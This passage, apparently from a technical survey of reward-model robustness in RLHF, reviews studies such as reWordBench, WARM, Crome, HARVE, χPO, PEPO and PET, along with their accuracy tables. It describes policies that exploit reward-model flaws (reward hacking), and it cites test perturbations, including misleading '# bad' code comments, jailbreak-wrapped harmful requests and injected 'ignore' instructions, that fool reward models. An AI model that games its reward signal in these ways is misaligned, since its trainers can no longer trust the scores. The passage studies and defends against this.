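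LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model trained to judge English summaries of posts. In English, the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred 72.3 percent of the time. Translating the posts into French, Spanish and German lowered this to 70.3 percent, translating the summaries to 65.7 percent, and translating both to 64.4 percent. Shifting the answers therefore reduced accuracy more than shifting the prompts. Even when the researchers turned the posts into random words, accuracy fell less than they expected, so the model was probably judging many summaries without much regard to the posts.

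The model also became overconfident. The average gap between its Bradley-Terry probabilities and how often it was right grew from 14.5 percentage points in English to 20.0 with translated summaries. In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light damage to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and confidence fell to match only when the damage was heavy. Slightly unfamiliar answers therefore pose more risk than very unfamiliar ones, and a policy probably writes many of them early in training.

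Newer and larger reward models are also fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. It rewrites the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and changing code layout, and tests ten of the highest-scoring reward models on the results. In the table, the first four rows show whichever model did worst after each change, and the last three show Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

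| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Comment "# bad" on each line of the correct code, "# good" on the wrong code | 96% | 10% |
| Harmful request wrapped in a text designed to defeat refusals | 91% | 8% |
| Prompt in a cipher that moves each letter two places | 92% | 19% |
| Better answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 87% | 44% |
| Final answers to maths problems swap formats | 95% | 73% |
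| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% | 75% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and eight of the ten models scored below that on that test. An accuracy of 10 percent means the comments reversed almost every ranking. When Wu and colleagues put "# bad" on both programs, the model in the first row still scored 90 percent, so it could tell the programs apart, but misleading comments affected its rankings more than the code did.

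The maths result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct maths solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one has it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the format. The classifier with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

Ordinary users rarely write code comments to fool a grader, but policy training can produce such comments because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including text that no user would write.

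### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and then merge them into one. All $M$ models start from the same pretrained language model. They see the preference pairs in different orders, use slightly different learning rates and dropout settings, and may start from different checkpoints of the same instruction-tuning run. If $\phi_i$ is the list of all the weights in model $i$, the merged model has the weights

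$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i .$$

Weight averaging works here because fine-tuning moves each reward model only a short way from a common starting point. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. Ramé and colleagues checked that averaging two reward models' weights gave a model at least as accurate as the corresponding average of their accuracies. They also train the scoring layer by itself before fine-tuning the rest, since a randomly initialized layer can disrupt the pretrained features.

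To a first approximation, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging scores. The difference appears when a model has to both extract a feature and give it weight in the score. Suppose that each training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and that a run which misses the feature neither extracts it nor gives it any weight. Let $c_j$ be the feature's contribution to the score in a run that uses it. With many runs, the two kinds of average approach

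$$\text{scores: } \sum_j p_j\,c_j, \qquad\qquad \text{weights: } \sum_j p_j^2\,c_j .$$

Averaging scores counts each feature in proportion to $p_j$, the fraction of runs that learn it. Averaging weights counts it in proportion to $p_j^2$, because it averages the feature's extraction and scoring separately before multiplying them, and each average contributes a factor of $p_j$. If 90 percent of runs learn a sound feature, 20 percent learn a quirk (for instance, from memorizing mislabelled pairs), and both have the same $c_j$, the sound feature counts 4.5 times as much as the quirk when scores are averaged and about 20 times as much when weights are averaged.

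The derivation assumes a linear model with features that do not overlap, but an experiment matched its prediction. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the training labels and compared the two averages for a pair of reward models. The merged model fitted the flipped labels less well and was more accurate on summaries from other language models, though by less than about one percentage point.

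Policy training showed larger differences. A policy trained against six merged reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the preference pairs, so the test would not detect that model's mistakes. The researchers had also chosen the six models for their accuracy on the shifted test summaries, which a developer without labels from the new distribution could not do. Merging ten delayed overoptimization but did not raise the peak. Merging two gave better policies than averaging the scores of two, but the researchers did not test a larger score ensemble because running one would have taken too much compute.

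Reward models can be merged only if they start from the same pretrained model. Merging also doesn't remove an error that every run learns. For example, if all the reward models favour long summaries, $p_j$ is 1 for length, and squaring it still gives 1.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of a single network instead. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", train the copies so that different ones handle different inputs, and average them back into one set of layers. The evidence for this method is weak. On one test of helpfulness, the merged model was right 57.6 percent of the time, but the ordinary reward model it improved on was right only 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gold reward model used in the policy experiments had also been trained on the same preference data as the models it was grading.

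### Preserving what pretraining learned

A reward model replaces a language model's output layer with a scoring layer, which usually starts from random values. The first training updates can therefore damage the general language features that the network beneath it learned in pretraining. Freezing the network avoids this damage, but *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that a frozen network was right on 64 percent of ordinary test pairs, compared with 72 percent after normal training.

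Their method lets the network change but keeps the original output layer beside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. One layer learns to score answers, and the other must still be able to write the preferred answer. The combined loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big),$$

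where $\pi$ is the distribution over answers given by the original output layer, $\alpha$ sets the balance and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The second term falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable. Yang and colleagues arrived at it by asking for a reward model that does well even against a policy chosen to exploit it, and then simplifying. They also tried DPO losses as the second term, which did about as well with plenty of data and worse with little.

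The table gives accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The first test set comes from the same collection as the training pairs. The other two, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, have different prompts and answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
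| 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The regularized model trained on a tenth of the data did about as well on the two shifted sets as the ensemble trained on all the data. The gain was less consistent on RewardBench. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs rose from 68.2 to 78.3 percent, but with 2 billion parameters and 400,000 pairs, the ensemble and the regularized models scored within a point of each other.

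In Yang and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, the 7-billion-parameter regularized model reached a gold reward of about 1.5 in best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. The regularized models were also robust in PPO and when 25 percent of the labels were flipped. The gold model and these 7-billion-parameter reward models came from the same family of pretrained models, so the experiment could have missed errors they shared.

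The researchers released their reward models openly. Wu and colleagues tested two public models with GRM, the method's abbreviation, in their names. These are the models that fell to 10 percent on the commented code and 19 percent on the cipher. Better features do not stop a reward model from relying on a misleading cue if that cue was never misleading in its training data.

### Training on rewritten answers

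A more direct remedy is to show the reward model the variation it should ignore. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer $y$ in a training set to give $\tilde y$. Their data consist of answers with human ratings $s$ instead of preference pairs, and they minimize the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the two wordings. Suppose an answer has a rating of 3, and the model gives 3.0 to the original and 2.2 to the paraphrase. With the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 10$, the second term adds a penalty of 6.4. Adding the paraphrase to the data with the same rating would instead add 0.64. A heavy penalty has a drawback, because the second term would be zero for a model that gave every answer the same score.

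This table compares accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs with the average after the reWordBench changes.

| Category | Ordinary model: original → changed | Regularized model: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The regularized model loses less accuracy in every category, partly because it starts lower. The right-hand figure in each cell is a fairer test, and by that measure the model gains 3 to 4 points in three categories and loses 2 in safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety is an exception because the training data contain no safety examples. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary data gave about half of the improvement in chat but very little of it in hard chat.

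Training on paraphrases helped against changes that look nothing like paraphrases. In hard chat, the average loss from all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The penalty seems to make the model less sensitive to surface form in general, but the small improvement on paraphrases is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learns to treat paraphrases as equivalent.

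The regularized reward model also led to modestly better answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, or to choose answers for further fine-tuning. A language-model judge preferred the regularized model's results in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the share was 52 to 58 percent, on samples of 100 to 250 prompts.

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model which differences to ignore, but not which qualities to reward. Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds preference pairs for both purposes. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example,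 it might change the temperature in a correct answer about the boiling point of water, leaving the answer equally fluent but wrong. The original and the rewrite form a new preference pair, with the better version labeled as preferred.

The rewriting is imperfect. For example, a more complete answer tends to be longer, so training on these pairs alone could strengthen a bias towards length. Crome therefore also attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If the new question is how to prune roses, two answers about boiling water are equally useless, whatever their length or style. Training pushes their scores towards equality, which penalizes a reward model that favors longer answers regardless of the question.

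Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The method's main advantage is that developers do not have to list the superficial cues in advance, since they usually discover those cues only after a policy has exploited them. But they do have to trust the language model's list of good qualities. If the list omits something users care about, the reward model will not learn it from the new preference pairs and may even learn from the ties to disregard it.

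Srivastava and colleagues report that their reward model improved average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent in safety and 7.2 percent in reasoning. Their introduction also gives the average improvement as 4.5 percent, so its exact size is uncertain. The model was more robust than the baselines on reWordBench, and it kept its advantage in best-of-$n$ selection as $n$ grew. Large values of $n$ are a useful test because rare flaws in a reward model matter more when it has many answers to choose from.

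### Editing a finished reward model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) repairs a reward model without retraining it. Most reward models compute their final score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state for the prompt and answer and $w$ is a list of weights that is the same for every input. If a direction in hidden-state space represents a deceptive feature, a developer can change $w$ so that moving $h$ in that direction no longer raises the score.

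Finding the direction takes matched pairs of a good answer and a flawed one that the reward model wrongly scores higher. The researchers average the difference between the two hidden states over all such pairs for one type of flaw. They repeat this for the three or four types on which the model does worst, and build a matrix $P$ that extracts from any vector the part lying along those directions. The new weights are

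$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w .$$

In two dimensions, suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and the flaw lies along the first axis, so that $Pw = (3, 0)$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 4)$, and the flaw no longer affects the score. Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ gives $(-0.75, 4)$, and the flaw lowers the score. The researchers used a small validation set to choose $\alpha$ separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was above 1. One model's value was 2.5, which reverses the flaw's original effect and makes it 50% larger. An edit this strong will also lower the scores of good answers that share the feature.

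To test the method, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs, most of them about law, policy and compliance. Lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping the length almost the same. When the flaw was the removal of caveats from careful legal advice, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the careful version higher in only 21 percent of pairs.

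On held-out pairs with the targeted types of flaw, the edit raised accuracy by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the reward model. These gains average about 24 points, although the researchers' summary gives 21.1. Accuracy on the other types of flaw changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data helped less for every model.

The gains on targeted flaws are large and consistent enough to take seriously, but they concern flaws the developer already knows about. The same pipeline generated the pairs used to find the directions and the pairs used to test them, so each direction could partly reflect the rewriting model's style. RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, provides a check on this. Seven of the eight models improved on its hard questions, most by 1 to 7 points, and one did not change. The 3-billion-parameter model that had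 trouble with caveats improved overall but fell from 36 to 29 percent in maths.

### The reward implied by a DPO-trained model

A policy trained with DPO implicitly assigns each answer $y$ a reward of $\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$, the scaled log-ratio used in the DPO margin. An explicit reward model instead applies a scoring layer to the hidden state. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but the implicit reward usually ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

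Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. This counts against the common explanation that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to do both. Their test was a puzzle whose correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. On new puzzles, the implicit model told correct routes from wrong ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but never produced a correct route itself.

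Their explanation is that implicit rewards are tied to particular words. This is easiest to see when every answer is a single token, the unit of text that a language model writes at each step. A token's probability depends on its own row in the model's output matrix and on the hidden state for the prompt. Suppose training changes only that matrix. For a pair of tokens $y_w$ and $y_l$, the DPO loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities. The normalizing terms cancel in that difference, so the update changes only the rows for those two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training therefore keep their original rows and have equal implicit rewards, so the model can only guess which is better. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their hidden states resemble those of good and bad answers it has seen.

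On longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. They score answers using the language model's word probabilities, which must add to one at each position, so raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym. Razin and colleagues trained both explicit and implicit reward models, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to favour answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. They wrote four answers of each kind and then paraphrased them. Both types of reward model were perfect on the original answers. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time.

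The researchers then used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two realistic datasets: UltraFeedback, which contains general conversations, and RewardMATH, which contains solutions to maths problems. For models trained on UltraFeedback, they changed the wording by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French or Spanish, and changed the subject by switching to maths and code. For models trained on RewardMATH, they changed the wording by using a different set of maths solutions, and changed the subject by switching to conversation and code.

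| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Change in wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Change in subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Change in wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Change in subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better whenever the wording changed, and on maths they were nearly perfect while implicit models were close to guessing. Explicit models still lost accuracy on paraphrased and translated conversations, in line with the reWordBench results. But when models trained on conversations judged maths and code, the implicit ones were ahead by about 10 points. Reliance on particular words cannot explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues do not identify its cause. Their figures measure how well each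 model ranks existing answers, so they do not directly show how good a DPO-trained policy's own answers are.

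## Pessimistic and conservative objectives

Reward models are more accurate on some answers than on others, but the standard training objective treats all their scores as equally reliable. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each half the time.

| Answer | Estimated reward | Possible error | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | ±1.0 | 0.1 |
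| B | 1.0 | ±0.1 | 0.9 |

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective gives answer A 73 percent of the time, because its estimate is slightly higher. A pessimistic objective uses the last column instead, and the probability of answer A falls to 0.03 percent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that both RLHF and DPO lack this pessimism.

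### Pessimism and coverage

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give a compact definition of pessimism. Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the estimated reward, and suppose the true reward lies within $\kappa(x,y)$ of it. The pessimistic policy maximizes the KL-penalized reward under the worst rewards in that range. Lowering an answer's reward can never raise a policy's average, so the worst case for every answer is $\hat r - \kappa$. Putting this into the exact solution from which DPO starts gives

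$$\pi_{\text{pess}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y))/\beta}.$$

This is the ordinary solution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$ and then rescaled, so a developer could in principle apply pessimism to a finished DPO model without retraining it.

$\kappa$ is hard to find. Ahmed, Wang and Wang compute it from how often annotators compared each answer with the others, directly or through a chain of comparisons. That works when a few answers recur many times. In a small grid game, their method earned 7 percent more reward than DPO and broke the rules 73 percent less often. But a language model's answers rarely repeat, so for a 500-million-parameter model they used a score based on DPO's log-probability gaps instead. Accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58 percent. Pessimistic methods for language models differ mainly in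 what they use in place of $\kappa$.

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a policy with a coverage coefficient. If the answers in the dataset came from the reference policy, it is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and grows as coverage gets worse. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the coefficient is 2 if the reference policy gives that answer half the time, and a million if the reference policy gives it once in a million attempts.

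Under a single-policy coverage guarantee, the number of preference pairs needed to come close to any chosen policy's average reward depends only on that policy's coefficient. Methods without pessimism usually have only an all-policy guarantee, which depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies the model could represent. They may need data even on the one-in-a-million answer, because training could otherwise overrate it and choose it. A single-policy guarantee ensures results close to those of any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy, but not the best possible answers.

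### A stronger penalty on rare answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive their method, χPO, from the way a reward model's errors carry over to a new policy. Let $e$ be the error on an answer, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square size over the reference policy's answers. Reweighting those answers and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

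$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

The error a policy can exploit therefore grows at most with the square root of its coverage coefficient. A penalty of $\beta C(\pi)$ grows faster, so $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, $C(\pi)$ is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, which gives the method its name.

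The KL divergence offers no such protection because it uses only the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a policy gives 1 percent of its probability to an answer that the reference policy would write with probability one in a billion. That answer adds about 0.16 to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the coverage coefficient. If the reward model greatly overrates the answer, a KL penalty will hardly discourage it.

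χPO changes one line of DPO. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The DPO margin is $\beta(\log z_w - \log z_l)$, and χPO replaces it with

$$\beta\big(\phi(z_w)-\phi(z_l)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z .$$

The new term $z$ comes from the χ² penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty because a χ² penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, which breaks DPO's derivation. The method also clips very large margins.

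Switching from DPO to χPO can reverse which of two policies has the lower loss. In the earlier DPO example, policy B had the lower loss even though it made the preferred answer less likely. Under χPO, the margin of policy A, which made the preferred answer more likely, rises from 0.5 to 1.23, while policy B's stays at about 0.7. Policy A now has the lower loss, at 0.26 compared with 0.40 for B.

Huang and colleagues also construct a case with four answers and two candidate reward functions that differ only in which of two rare answers they rate highly. With 100 preference pairs and the probabilities below, about 13 percent of datasets contain neither rare answer. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. The last two columns show the best policies under the wrong reward function with $\beta = 0.1$.

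| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Estimated reward | KL penalty | χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fair | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | <0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The true average reward is 0.26 for the reference policy, 0.20 with the KL penalty, and 0.47 with the χPO penalty. Neither method can find the good rare answer, but χPO settles on the fair one. Doubling $\beta$ would raise the KL-penalized policy's reward to 0.42, so a better setting fixes much of the problem in this case. In a more elaborate construction, DPO fails at every value of $\beta$.

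The general guarantee compares χPO's policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. If $J$ is the true average reward and $n$ the number of pairs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ limits the differences between the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the answers in the data, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the language model can represent the ideal policy for the new objective. The best $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which is unknown in practice, and choosing $\beta$ without it replaces $C(\pi^*)$ in the bound with its square. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so the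 theorem shows how the error scales but is of little use for predicting its size. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences need not come from a score for each answer, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Their experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

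| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses a standard DPO setting, and the difference between the methods there is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because at equal $\beta$ χPO applies the full KL penalty plus a second penalty. The methods' best results in the table are nearly the same, so the experiment is stronger evidence that χPO protects against poor settings than that it produces better summaries.

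χPO needs no extra models and showed no measurable loss at the standard setting. It would restrict the policy too much when the reward estimates are right and the best answers are rare. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the χPO penalty can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as before, while a KL penalty allows a factor of about 22,000. If the reference policy writes the best kind of answer once in a thousand attempts, the χPO policy can write it at most 1.1 percent of the time, even when good data would justify a larger increase.

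### Pessimism when another model wrote the data

χPO measures coverage by the reference policy's probabilities, but many developers train on answers that other models wrote. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a varied pool of language models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI does not release. An answer can then be common in the data and rare under the reference policy, or the reverse.

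Barla and colleagues demonstrate the problem using an example with three possible answers. The best one makes up 93 percent of the answers in the data, but the reference policy gives it once in 4,000 attempts and almost always gives a worse one. χPO treats the high estimate for the best answer as unreliable and still favors the worse one. The mismatch is extreme, but the error should worry developers because χPO discounts the answer with the most evidence behind it.

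PEPO measures uncertainty by the disagreement among members of an ensemble. It divides the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one member, a LoRA adapter, on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. After a correction that puts the members on a common scale, the output policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it. Suppose three members give answer A probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32, and answer B probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.30. Answer B has the higher average, but if the scale corrections are equal, PEPO makes A more than five times as likely as B, because the minimums are 0.28 and 0.05.

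Summing the minimums over all possible answers is infeasible, but rejection sampling avoids the sum. One member writes an answer, and the program accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's minimum divided by that member's own probability for it. The program accepts answer A from the first member 93 percent of the time and answer B 7 percent of the time. When the members disagree about most answers, the program rejects many attempts and replies slowly. For their large experiments, Barla and colleagues therefore combined the members one token at a time, which is faster but only approximates the policy in the proof.

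PEPO has a single-policy guarantee that requires no knowledge of the distribution that produced the answers. The guarantee covers only the tabular case, in which the prompts and answers form finite lists and the model learns about each entry separately. The number of pairs required grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers, so the guarantee is of little use for free text. The theory also calls for far more ensemble members than the experiments used. For 1,000 prompts with 20 possible answers each and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives 56 members, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three.

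On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose and then fell over several passes through the data, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The next table shows each method's win rate against the starting model at its best pass, measured on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. DPO+SFT adds a term to DPO that trains the policy to imitate the preferred answers.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
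| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard errors. But this result compares an ensemble with single policies, and in Coste and colleagues' reward-model experiments, using several models produced much of the gain even without pessimism. The three-answer test is better evidence that the unknown data distribution matters, because χPO did well there when the reference policy matched the data and failed when it did not.

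With good data, PEPO's main drawback is that each ensemble member learns from only a fraction of it. Two of the models performed worse when $L$ grew too large, and in a test with 20 possible answers, ensembles larger than three learned more slowly. Adapters keep the extra memory small, but generation is slower than with DPO. The result is also not a single trained model, so a developer can use PEPO as the last stage of training but cannot easily train its output further.

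### Pessimism in the reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model and then let the policy maximize its score freely. Their method, PET, begins with an ordinary reward model $r$ and fine-tunes it to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}}) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + c\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the preference pairs and $c$ is a fixed weight. In each round, the starting policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the one that $r$ currently scores highest. A separate answer from the reference policy serves as $y_{\text{ref}}$. Training lowers the winner's score relative to the ordinary answer unless doing so would contradict the preference data. High scores survive only where the recorded choices support them.

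Adversarial methods of this type usually have to train a policy against a reward model that keeps changing, which is unstable. Best-of-n selection avoids this training. No other way of choosing one answer from the same 64 can score higher than taking the highest-scoring one, so the opponent is always as strong as those answers allow.

The fine-tuned, pessimistic reward model fitted the preference pairs about as well as the original. On Reddit summaries judged by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-64 selection beat human-written summaries 39.2 percent of the time with the pessimistic model and 32.0 percent with the original. With best-of-128 selection, the figures were 36.8 and 34.2 percent, so the pessimistic model's advantage was smaller where one would expect more overoptimization.

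### Whether the KL penalty is too weak or too cautious

Huang and colleagues hold that KL regularization is too weak, while Xu and colleagues hold that it makes training too cautious. They can both be partly right, because KL divergence may be a poor measure of risk. It barely increases when the policy puts a small amount of probability on a wildly overrated answer, but it increases a lot with large changes that may do no harm. Their remedies still conflict, since χPO penalizes distance from the reference policy more heavily, while PET corrects the scores and removes the penalty.

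The central evidence for PET is a comparison of four policies trained with PPO on the summarization task.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic model lowered performance by almost five points, though Xu and colleagues used only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done less harm. The best pessimistic policy was only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with its KL penalty, so PET replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it.

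The third result in PET's favour is the KL divergence of 114. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage coefficient is at least $e$ raised to the KL divergence, which here is more than $10^{49}$. χPO's theory gives no useful guarantee for such a policy, but the judge rated the policy's summaries as highly as those of one that had stayed close to the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. A reward model that has learned something general about summaries can remain accurate on texts that the reference policy would almost never write, and the coefficient does not measure that accuracy.

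The theoretical argument for dropping the penalty is weaker. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of reward and observe that adding a KL term to their objective would make the bound larger, but a larger upper bound doesn't mean worse performance. The theorem also covers only best-of-$n$ policies, which can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, because the answer has to appear among the $n$ attempts. Their coverage coefficient, measured against the policy that generates the attempts, is therefore at most 64 in this setup. Policies covered by the theorem are strictly limited in how far they can move from that policy even without a KL penalty, so the theorem does not apply to the unrestricted PPO run in the table.

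Comparisons of PET and χPO slightly favour PET. Averaged over two random seeds, PET with PPO beat human summaries 41.4 percent of the time, while χPO beat them 38.2 percent of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, PET won 55.0 percent against χPO and 51.2 percent against plain DPO, each with an error of one or two points. On a second task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, PET scored 98.3 in the first run, against 95.0 for DPO and 92.8 for χPO. PET's reported two-run average of 96.1 implies a second score of about 93.9, below DPO's. All these results come from 1-billion-parameter models, and no experiment varied how much of PET's optimization happened on unfamiliar answers.

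On present evidence, an ordinary reward model needs a penalty on distance from the reference policy, but a reward model fine-tuned with PET may not. Even with good data, PET requires an extra round of fine-tuning with 64 generated answers per prompt, and keeping the usual KL penalty afterwards may lower quality. The sentiment task used only about a quarter of the standard dataset, which should favor cautious methods, so whether and how much PET's pessimism hurts performance when data is plentiful has not been measured.

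### Treating the reward as a distribution

The methods above all produce a single score for each answer. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start from a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards, each with a probability. They ask which single number should replace the reward in the KL-penalized objective, and find two solutions that differ in sign.

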